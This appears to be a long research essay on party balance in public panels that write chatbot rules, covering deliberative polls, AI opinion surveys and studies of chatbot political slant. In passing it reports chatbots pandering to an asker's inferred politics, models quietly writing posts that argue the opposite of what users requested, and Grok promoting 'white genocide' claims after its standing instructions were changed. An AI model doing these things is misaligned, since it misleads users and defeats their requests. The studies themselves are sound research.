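| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9, 3.2 | 7.0, 6.5 | 3.1, 3.3 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.4, 6.5 | 4.6, 4.6 | 1.7, 1.9 |

Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for the savings bonds, an idea from one of the party's own presidential candidates, fell from 62% to 21%. Democrats also became less supportive of the $15 minimum wage, partly because a national figure doesn't reflect local differences. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

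By Fishkin and colleagues' count, the parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the movement was statistically significant on 19. The 19 include the trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favor. By their published averages, the gap grew on only three proposals, the last three in the table, and none of those increases was significant.

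When the parties moved closer, it was usually because both shifted in the same direction by different amounts. Their averages moved in the same direction on 19 of the 26 proposals, though one of them often barely moved. Republicans and Democrats both turned against a cut in the corporate tax rate, for instance, but Republicans started out more in favor of it. The gap can also shrink because one party starts near the end of the scale. Democrats began at 8.7 on DACA and could rise by at most 1.3 points, so if everyone found the same argument persuasive, Republicans would almost inevitably move more.

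Similar caution applies to participants who began at 0 or 10. On all 26 proposals, the extreme groups from the two parties ended up closer together. Some convergence was almost inevitable, because people often give slightly different answers when asked twice, and someone who has answered 10 can only stay there or move down. But the control group could drift inward in the same way, and the difference between participants and controls was significant on all 26 proposals.

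On average, participants moved to the left on four of the five subjects and to the right on the economy, and their opinions did not end up halfway between the parties. Someone who dislikes that result might blame the briefings or the choice of experts. A party quota does little to protect against bias in either, because every group used the same materials, and all of them would have read any slanted pages on refugees. Supporters of each party on a panel may notice a slant, but it's safer to have people from both sides check the materials beforehand, as the organisers did. More than 90% of participants in each party strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

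Discussion can also change which proposals pass under a rule that requires agreement across groups. Before the weekend, 89% of Democrats but 36% of Republicans supported DACA, so a rule requiring a majority in each party would have blocked it. Afterward, 95% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported it. The trade agreement also would have failed before the weekend and passed after it, as Republican support rose from 23% to 62%. A developer that uses such a rule should therefore hold the decisive vote after the discussion. If it screens out divisive proposals beforehand, it may discard some that both parties would have accepted.

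On the 21 proposals that were not extremely polarized, the parties moved significantly closer on only five. They probably started closer together on most of these than on the extremely polarized ones. The same may be true of many rules for chatbots, and on those rules a weekend of discussion is unlikely to bring the parties much closer.

### Feelings about the other party

Affective polarization fell too. Fishkin and colleagues measured it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. People's ratings of their own party changed little, as did all ratings in the control group.

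People who had given the most extreme answers on policy warmed the most toward the other party. Republicans who chose 0 or 10 on at least 16 of the 26 polarized proposals raised their rating of Democrats from 5 to 29, though there were only ten of them, and a rating that starts at 5 can hardly go lower. The 38 Democrats who met the same threshold raised their rating of Republicans from 8 to 24. Fishkin and colleagues suspect that people with extreme views had previously had the least serious contact with the other side.

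Even after these increases, both parties' average ratings of each other were well below 50, so participants still disliked the other party, though less intensely. That may be enough for a panel that has to write rules together, because listening to one another's objections matters more for that work than liking one another's parties.

### Whether the changes lasted

The organisers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, about ten months later, and most of the changes had faded. Fishkin and colleagues scored each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants' average score fell from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend and was back up to 4.0 by July. On the economy, it rose from 4.3 to 4.8 and then returned to 4.3. The long-term effect on policy views, measured against the control group, seems to have disappeared. Feelings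 about the other party also reverted. Participants had gone home to their usual friends and news sources in the middle of a bitter presidential campaign.

Their voting intentions, however, differed from the control group's. In October 2020, 60% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31% for Donald Trump, compared with 45% and 41% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics, and were more likely to think their opinions were worth listening to.

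Some of the difference was probably there from the start, because the participants included fewer Republicans and leaned further left. To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to build a model that predicts a person's vote from earlier answers, including party, policy views and opinions of both candidates. The model was accurate for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those with middling policy scores, especially those without a college degree. That suggests the weekend had an effect, but the people who agreed to come may also have differed in ways the model left out. In a separate analysis, changes in policy views during the weekend accounted for only about two points of extra support for Biden.

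Opinions lasted better after the 2023 edition, which was held online and covered voting and elections. *America in One Room*, a summary by Helena, which ran the event with Stanford University and NORC, gives results from before the discussions, just after them and about three months later.

| Support for the proposal | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to felons after prison, all participants | 50% | 65% | 58% |
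| The same proposal, Republicans only | 35% | 57% | 48% |
| Allow online voter registration, Republicans only | 30% | 48% | 38% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries, all participants | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots, all participants | 57% | 64% | 64% |

In the first four rows, about half of the increase remained after three months. On ballot audits, the whole increase remained, largely because more Democrats had come to support an idea that Republicans already favored. Helena's summary covers only policy changes that remained significant compared with the control group, so it can't show how often opinions reverted. Three months is also much shorter than ten, and 2023 was not a presidential election year. Still, the results suggest that opinions formed in a weekend can last after people go home.

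The 2021 edition, on climate and energy, was larger. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports that 962 people deliberated online in 104 groups and that another 661 served as controls. Software moderated the discussions, limiting each turn to 45 seconds, prompting quiet members to speak and intervening when someone was uncivil. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. The organisers surveyed participants and controls again a year later, mainly to see whether deliberation had affected how people voted in the midterm elections.

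Fishkin and colleagues argue that the fading of deliberation's effects does not undermine a public consultation, whose purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is persuasive for a single decision, such as whether to sign a treaty, but less so for a chatbot's rules, which may stay in force for years. Suppose 61% of a panel's Republicans approve a rule in June, but only 45% still do the following April. The developer can accurately say that the rule had majority support among Republicans who had studied the question, but not that most of them still support it. It could ask the same members again after a year, and reconvene them if their opinions have shifted.

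### What the mix of parties contributed

The organisers never varied the party mix. Participants got briefings, experts and moderators, and spent a weekend in discussion with people from the other party, while the control group got none of this. The difference between the two groups therefore measures the combined effect. It can't tell us whether 13 Republicans at a table of their own, with the same booklet and experts, would have changed their minds about refugees.

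Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier Deliberative Polls that tested parts of the process separately. People who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion therefore seems to matter, but this result doesn't show whether it matters who takes part.

The main reason to expect trouble at a one-party table is group polarization, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his collaborators attribute to two causes. One is an unbalanced supply of arguments. Suppose ten people at a table of 13 think a chatbot should refuse to write satire about politicians, and three disagree. If everyone contributes two arguments, the group hears 20 for refusing and six against. Someone who arrived mildly in favor of refusing will hear many new reasons to favor it strongly. The other cause is social comparison, in which people notice where others stand and adjust their positions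 to fit in or to avoid seeming half-hearted.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that a Deliberative Poll weakens both causes. The briefings and moderators introduce arguments that a group would otherwise miss, and confidential questionnaires let participants keep their final opinions private. But neither safeguard requires a table with both parties. A table of thirteen Republicans would also have read the case for admitting refugees and rated the proposal in private. If the safeguards work as well as Fishkin and colleagues believe, a one-party table might have moderated its views too, and the mix of parties may explain less of the change in opinion than it first appears to.

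The mix probably still helped in ways that a booklet can't. Fishkin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments to others. If a Republican says that the country takes too many refugees, other Republicans may just nod, but a Democrat will ask why. People also bring experience that no briefing contains. Many participants in Dallas had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them. Some of those stories might have come up at a table of Republicans, but probably fewer.

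The case for mixing is stronger for feelings toward the other party. Fishkin and colleagues explain the warmer ratings by the contact hypothesis, which holds that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice, especially when the groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate and have institutional support. In Dallas, each table had to agree on questions for the experts, which gave Democrats and Republicans a shared task. A Deliberative Poll in Northern Ireland similarly led Protestants and Catholics to see each other's community as more trustworthy and more open to reason. It is hard to see how contact could have this effect at a table where the other side was absent.

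In ordinary settings, however, partisans tend to argue against whatever contradicts their views and accept whatever supports them. Fishkin and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people with extreme positions became more extreme, but they expected a better result in Dallas because of how the organisers ran the discussions. A developer that sets a party quota but leaves out balanced briefings and trained moderators shouldn't assume that its panel will behave like the one in Dallas.

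The existing data may allow a partial test of how the party mix at a table affects people's views. The organisers assigned people to tables at random, so the number of Republicans at each table would typically have varied by one or two around an average of three. Analysts could check whether Democrats changed their views more at tables with five Republicans than at tables with one, but with about 40 tables they would detect only a large effect. A better experiment would assign some people to mixed tables and others to one-party tables, and give them all the same briefings and experts.

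Members of a panel that writes a chatbot's constitution have to agree on a text, unlike participants in the Dallas Deliberative Poll. When they negotiate over wording and vote by raising their hands, everyone can see who is holding out. A Democrat who privately agrees with the Republicans about a rule may not want to say so in front of the other Democrats. Organisers can preserve some privacy by letting the tables draft rules together and asking members to approve or reject each one in confidence.

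### Lopsided tables

A balanced panel can still contain unbalanced groups, and members do most of their talking in groups. If 120 of the 523 people in Dallas were Republicans and the organisers ignored party when they assigned tables, about 16 of the 40 tables would have had no more than two Republicans, and one would probably have had none. There would be fewer such tables if people who lean Republican were counted too. But a participant could easily have spent the whole weekend at a table where only one or two people made the Republican case.

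Giving the parties equal seats reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a panel of 45 Democrats, 45 Republicans and ten independents is divided at random into ten tables of ten, each table has about a 9% chance of getting two or fewer Republicans, and the same chance of getting two or fewer Democrats. On average, nearly two of the ten tables will have two or fewer members of one party. If each table drafts rules on a different subject, the table that writes about abortion might have seven Democrats and two Republicans. The rest of the panel can amend the draft later, but the people at that table will have decided which options to present and how to word them.

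This is easy to prevent. The recruiter already knows everyone's party, so the organisers can use it to assign seats. Five tables get five Democrats, four Republicans and one independent, and the other five get four Democrats, five Republicans and one independent. Within those limits, a lottery can still decide who sits where. The organisers don't need to tell members how they arranged the tables, and no volunteer loses a place on the panel because of it. Organisers who decide against a party quota can still balance the tables this way, using whatever mix of people was selected for the panel by lottery.

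If opinions on the panel's subject don't divide by party, organisers who asked about them on the sign-up form can give each table a mix of opinions as well as a mix of parties.

A very small camp is harder to seat. If its five members were spread across ten tables, each would be the only one at their table and might keep quiet. Seating them as a pair and a group of three gives each an ally but leaves eight tables with no one from the camp. The organisers could move the two groups to new tables after every session, so that after five sessions each table would have heard from one of the groups. But participants in Dallas kept the same table all weekend so that they could get to know one another, and moving people around would lose some of that familiarity.

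## Where opinion on AI divides by party

Balancing the parties, across a whole panel or at each table, matters most on questions where Democrats and Republicans disagree, but they want similar things on many questions about AI. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, published the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over (Anthropic, 2026). In the survey, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried that AI would take jobs.

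YouGov did the fieldwork in November and December 2025, with quotas in each state for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. The weights covered the same traits and the state itself. Neither the quotas nor the weights included party, although YouGov uses it to weight its own samples. The survey may have had too many supporters of one party, but with gaps this small between the parties, a modest surplus would hardly change the totals.

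Some other traits divided people more than party did. Among those who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all. Similarly, 46% of these daily users feared that people will become unable to think for themselves, compared with 62% of non-users. Both 16-point gaps are about three times the party gap on jobs, so a recruiter for a panel on AI and work would gain more from balancing users and non-users than from balancing parties. But on regulation, the heaviest users hardly differed from everyone else.

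Broad wording may make the parties look closer than they are. Someone who wants subsidies for chipmakers and someone who wants to ban companion chatbots can both say government should be involved in AI. Anthropic also asked about eight policy areas separately. Only privacy and child safety drew majority support for more than a minimal government role. The party gap was narrowest on national security, at three points.

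### Small gaps and large ones

Anthropic has a stake in what the public wants from AI companies, so it helps to compare its figures with other polls. Pew Research Center (2025) asked about general feelings toward AI in June 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on confidence in government and companies, using Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers 1,000 adults interviewed in March, and a Fox News poll covers 1,002 registered voters interviewed in May. Two more results come from news reports: ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* and The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

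| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 point | Pew Research Center |
| Not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate | 63% | 59% | 4 points | Verasight |
| Worried that AI will take jobs | 67% | 62% | 5 points | Anthropic |
| Government should be involved in AI | 79% | 68% | 11 points | Anthropic |
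| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | 12 points | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% | 13 points | Gottfried and colleagues |
| The US should coordinate with other countries on AI | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 points | Fox News |
| Government has done too little about AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points | ScienceBlog |
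| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 points | The Brighter Side of News |

The pollsters used different wording and samples, so a difference of a few points between rows means little, but wording and sampling can't explain why the party gaps range from 1 point to 65. The gaps are small on questions about people's own worries and larger on questions that involve the government, foreign countries or a politician.

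Answers to the question about Harris and Trump mostly reflect which of the two a person supports. Even so, the partisan gap on AI was smaller than the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy, which were 75 or 76 points in the same survey. Some 22% of each party said Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI regulation, while only 6 or 7% said so about immigration. Matt Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said shared concern about AI "offers real potential rewards to either party", according to the Miami Herald (2026). If one party claims the issue, voters may follow, and the small gaps in the table may widen.

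One partisan gap has already reversed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%. The most likely reason is that Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. People may have kept their views of AI and changed only their opinion of who would regulate it. That would also explain why most Democrats want the government involved in AI while most of them doubt that it will regulate well. It would differ from the earlier hypothetical in which the parties swap positions, where supporters took up new views because their leaders did.

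Opinion of AI companies has also begun to divide by party. Gottfried and colleagues found almost no party gap in 2024, when about six in ten people in each party lacked confidence in the companies. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar change in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations, and links it to the administration's support for AI development and deregulation. A value panel works for one of these companies, so the same change could affect which Democrats volunteer for one.

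### The fight over biased chatbots

Politicians and commentators have argued most directly about whether chatbots take sides. Conservatives complained first about ChatGPT, which in 2023 reportedly wrote a poem praising Joe Biden but refused to write one praising Donald Trump. According to a Fox News article, critics claim that the leading chatbots rely on left-leaning news outlets and silence opposing views. Slant and refusal are separate complaints, because a chatbot might describe both sides of the abortion debate in slanted terms without refusing anything, or describe them fairly but refuse to write a speech for one of them.

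In July 2025 the White House issued an order against "woke AI". *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mandate for "ideologically neutral" AI that covers all government contractors. The order concerns what the government buys, but companies that want federal contracts have a reason to adjust the models they sell to everyone, and Stray and colleagues report that companies have tuned their models against various tests of neutrality. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall objected that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to enforce neutrality without government censorship. He wrote that technology executives would in effect choose the models' politics until someone had better tools.

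People on the other side worry that the pressure will push chatbots to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that changing chatbots to please administration officials would undermine trust in them. Critics have accused Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, of ignoring sources critical of Musk and Trump. In May 2025, Grok also began promoting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted, after someone changed its standing instructions. Supporters of both parties thus have reason to fear that someone powerful will alter a chatbot's answers, though they disagree about who is likely to do it.

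The order does not seem to have changed the main chatbots' political leanings much. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven of them and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six models and found that most still leaned left. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all replied that they design their chatbots not to favor a side. Nobody involved now defends a biased chatbot, so the dispute has turned to what counts as bias and who should measure it.

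### Letting users judge

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw slant in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven.

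The parties therefore agreed more on the direction of the slant than on its size. A panel with too many Democrats would probably still ask the developer to correct the slant, but by less than a balanced panel would want.

Asked about the death penalty, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it, because that would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and users rated the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Users trusted answers like this more and said they were more likely to use the model. But Hall acknowledges that readers can also find a true statement slanted. An even-handed answer may also favor leaving the law as it is.

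Stray and colleagues asked a slightly different question: whether people approve of an answer. They chose 20 disputes over values, such as abortion and gun control, and took 200 questions about them from Reddit posts. Each of their 7,434 American participants stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had produced it. The table gives average approval, from 0 to 1, among people on each side of an issue.

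| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, with no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, with no special instructions | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, with no special instructions | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Grok, with no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, told to give a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

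People who disagree about guns can evidently agree about how a chatbot should discuss them. Each camp rated an answer that presented both sides only about 0.06 lower than an answer written to please that camp. The gap was even smaller when participants rated the answers' fairness.

The compromise lost more approval on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion when the answer added the other side's view, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to hearing the other side at all. They also found that views on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether a person was otherwise liberal or conservative. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still be badly unbalanced on either subject.

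Grok's overall scores from liberals and conservatives were nearly equal because its differences on individual issues cancelled out in the average. It pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. A developer who checks only the overall score would miss these differences and might conclude that Grok was neutral.

### Tests that limit the answer

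The Washington Post sorted chatbots' answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

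The Post had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and removed these conditions one after another. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
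| Same conditions, repeated | Similar | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions about style | 34% | 9% |
| No style instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Thirty words leave room for little more than one argument. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title may also have nudged the models toward essays that defend a single position, though that effect was within the margin of error. The fringe questions included whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. The Post treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer, but most Republicans would probably say no. The author kept only questions on which at least 30% of each party favored the answer assigned to its side.

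By a stricter standard, GPT-5.5 still showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side in 73% of the remaining answers and Claude in 30%, even though both usually presented the other side's arguments. The two AI models that scored the answers may be politically biased themselves, but one of them had matched the Post's labels on 178 of 180 answers.

Multiple-choice tests limit answers even more. An early critique, *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, asked GPT-3.5 for its opinion on 62 political statements. The model refused 33 times, but gave opinions much more often when it had to choose from a list. Such tests show which way a model leans when forced to pick a side, but most users never force it to.

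Models' answers also depend on how the person asking is introduced. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ widely. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77% of the questions. When the question began with "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to 14 to 43%. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85 to 93%.

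Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models treat an anonymous tester as left-leaning. Asked what answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, and when asked who that person was, they nearly always guessed a researcher, a pollster or an academic. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) similarly describe how language models form an implicit picture of the user and base their answers on it. Part of the asymmetry may arise because a model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. Still, a score from one anonymous prompt can't show what answers a Republican user would get.

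### Asking from real accounts

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, gives preliminary results from 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races. In the four days before the November 2026 midterms, a browser extension put the same political questions to each person's own ChatGPT account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Memory lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Two AI judges, which weren't told which answers had used memory, scored them from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side).

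ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so the team measured this random variation by comparing answers given under the same memory setting. Turning memory on or off changed the slant by 0.12 standard deviations beyond that variation, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. If the shift is the same size for both parties, answers to a Democrat and a Republican would differ by roughly 0.2 points, too little for most readers to notice in a single answer. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

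Some individual changes were larger than the average. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the score went from a neutral 0 without memory to −3 with it, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices, it went from −1.5 to 0. Both answers moved toward the user's party, so personalization can cancel a slant for one user and create one for another.

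This effect is tiny compared with the one Törnberg and Schimmel found, probably because the cues were weaker. Törnberg and Schimmel stated the asker's party in the question. The Princeton team never told ChatGPT anyone's party, so it could only infer it from old conversations, and many people may have discussed only everyday tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets. Free-text answers can also change slightly in emphasis, whereas a multiple-choice answer either changes or stays the same. Simulated users, such as the AI-driven personas that *AI Pandering* (2026) describes, let researchers control exactly what a chatbot learns about someone, but a persona built around politics may reveal far more than an ordinary user does.

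Different tests can give different results for the same model and all be correct. Suppose a forced-choice test asks a chatbot whether to abolish the death penalty, and it answers yes. The test records a left-leaning answer. When the question is open-ended, the chatbot gives each side a paragraph, and readers from both parties rate the answer as close to neutral. When the user account belongs to a retired police officer, the chatbot puts victims' families first, and an audit of real accounts records a shift to the right. The developer would need all three results, because a correction that fixes the forced-choice answer could make the open-ended one worse.

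The tests also use different versions of the models and different ideas of the center. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, users rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning of any company's. A year later, Stray and colleagues found that both sides approved of a newer Grok almost equally. xAI may have changed the model, but the first study measured perceived slant and the second measured approval. A reader can see that an answer leans left and approve of it for that reason.

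### Refusals and changed requests

Those tests provide little evidence about suppression. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro tested for it in a chapter of a report led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025). They turned news headlines into questions, such as whether the government should adopt some policy, then asked GPT and DeepSeek models to write social media posts answering yes and others answering no. The models never refused. But on 19 issues, when asked for a post answering no, both models wrote one answering yes 22% of the time. When asked for a post answering yes, GPT wrote one answering no 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%.

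Someone who asks for a post against a policy and gets one in favor of it has some reason to complain of censorship. But the pattern doesn't fit American party lines neatly. GPT resisted writing posts against free speech principles, and DeepSeek resisted writing posts claiming that China is destabilizing the Middle East. Some reversals may be ordinary mistakes, since arguing for "no" could be harder for models than arguing for "yes". To test the conservative complaint, researchers would need to compare how often a model reverses requests from each side.

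### What would divide a value panel

Few of these surveys asked people to write rules for a chatbot, so any forecast for a panel must rely on related questions. Panel members from both parties will probably want strong protection for private data and for children. They would probably also accept a rule that a chatbot should not tell people whom to vote for, because about six in ten people in each party are uncomfortable using one to choose a candidate. People who are uncomfortable with this may not want a ban, but the figures give no reason to expect one party to object much more than the other.

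A general rule about political speech may also pass easily. Most people on both sides approved of answers that gave each side a paragraph, so "present both sides fairly" should win support from both parties. Members will start to disagree when they decide which questions have two sides. One of Stray and colleagues' participants rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because they thought the other side was simply wrong. Another complained that Claude had called the case against birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". Someone who thinks the Constitution clearly guarantees birthright citizenship would see nothing wrong with the phrase, while an opponent would call it biased. On a panel of 100 drawn without regard to party, the side with more seats could decide which of these views the chatbot agrees with.

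Contested facts are likely to split the parties for a similar reason. A chatbot that reports what most experts think about climate change, vaccines or tariffs can end up taking a position that is seen as liberal in American politics. The panel would have to decide how firmly the chatbot should state the expert view, and whether it should also explain why some people reject it. Republicans may want more room for dissent on climate change than Democrats do. The parties' positions also change. Most Republicans opposed tariffs before Trump, so a panel balanced by party would have divided on tariffs quite differently in 2012 than in 2026.

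Democrats and Republicans have no obvious reason to disagree about a chatbot refusing to help someone steal a car, but they may well disagree about one refusing to write a Facebook post opposing transgender women in women's sports, as some chatbots have done. In the older survey data on offensive speech, education predicted people's answers better than party did, so party may not be the only division a recruiter needs to consider.

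Organisers can also create a party gap by how they word a question. If they ask whether "the government" should check chatbots for political bias, many members will think of the current president, and their answers may reverse after the next election, as confidence in regulation did between 2024 and 2026. Organisers could instead ask members to decide what powers an inspector should have before anyone knows which party will appoint the inspector.

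## Whether the politics of those consulted reaches the model

A panel's disagreements over school vouchers or climate change affect a chatbot's users only if they influence the chatbot's behavior, and one party's overrepresentation can shrink or grow at each step from recruitment to training. The best-documented exercises never compared a politically balanced panel with an unbalanced one, so finding out what a quota would have changed requires examining each step in turn.

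### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Huang and colleagues had a survey company recruit 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. They could not match race because the company's tools didn't track it, and they don't mention party.

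They invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter attracted spam. They expected the filter to cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But people who both read and talk about AI are probably a smaller group, and more interested in AI, than people who have heard of one chatbot. On some questions about AI, users and non-users differ more than Democrats and Republicans do, so the filter may have skewed the results more than the lack of a party quota did.

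Participants submitted their statements on Polis. After the team removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, 275 statements remained. It kept those with the highest group-aware consensus across the two opinion groups. The cutoff was about 0.72, which a statement reaches with 85% support in both groups.

With such a high cutoff, only a large party imbalance would have mattered. Suppose that 95% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans support a statement, that every participant belongs to one of the two parties, and that both opinion groups have the same mix of the two. The statement fails if Democrats make up 50% or even 60% of participants, and gets in only if they make up at least about two thirds.

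Several openly political statements failed. The opinion groups disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual rights and whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. A proposal not to train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion had little support overall. More Republican participants might have raised its support, but probably not to 85% in both groups.

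The final constitution had 75 principles. About half of its ideas also appear in Anthropic's own constitution, but the public's version emphasizes impartiality more. One principle calls for the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic".

Supporters of both parties can agree that a chatbot should be objective and still disagree about what objectivity requires. When the team asked whether climate change is real, the model trained on the public's principles first declined to judge, then added that the scientific consensus overwhelmingly indicates that climate change is real and caused by humans. The model trained on Anthropic's principles only declined. Participants had voted for objectivity without deciding how a chatbot should treat contested science, so the training process settled a question on which the parties may well differ. A party quota would not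 have helped if participants had still voted only on general principles. To give both parties a say, the organisers would have had to show participants possible answers about climate change.

### What the opinion test measured

Huang and colleagues trained the two models identically except for the constitution. They tested both on OpinionQA, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans from very liberal to very conservative. Both models resembled liberals more than conservatives. The public's constitution did not measurably change that tilt, but the model trained on it resembled every political group less, by 2 to 3 points. The team believes this is because that model refused more often to give an opinion.

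Participants may have wanted those refusals. Someone who asks for an impartial chatbot would probably be pleased if it declined to take a side on gun control, but on OpinionQA that refusal lowers the model's measured similarity to everyone. The lower scores therefore don't show that the public's principles failed.

These results also provide little evidence about party quotas. The experiment compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on a company's, and it included no model trained on principles from a party-balanced public. Both models also learned from the same text and the same human ratings of helpfulness. If the liberal tilt came from either of those, it could have persisted whoever wrote the constitution. The public's constitution did reduce stereotyping on all nine social dimensions that the team tested, but it contained no principle about which political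 opinions to hold, so there was little reason to expect it to move the model's opinions left or right.

Huang and colleagues found that most statements produced little disagreement, and they suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". Their data are not enough to confirm this, because they did not recruit by party and the opinion groups on Polis may not match the parties. They also chose not to analyse votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups.

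### Panels since then

Later exercises were larger or more deliberative, but the participant traits that companies published still don't include party affiliation. The table lists the traits organisers used to recruit participants, weight their answers or describe them.

| Exercise | Participants | Traits or method |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 in the US | Age, gender, income, geography, familiarity with AI |
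| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, 2023 | 40 in the US | Random selection of adults |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 in the US, 1,152 in three other countries | Gender, age, education, race (US weights) |
| Meta Community Forum, 2024 | Nearly 900 in five countries | Separate sample in each country |
| OpenAI's collective alignment and CoVal, 2025–26 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Age, gender, race, education, AI use, ability to read English |
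| Stanford's deliberation on AI policies, 2025 | 202 across the US, 52 in Colorado | Separate national and state samples |
| Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 in the US and India | Nationally representative samples |

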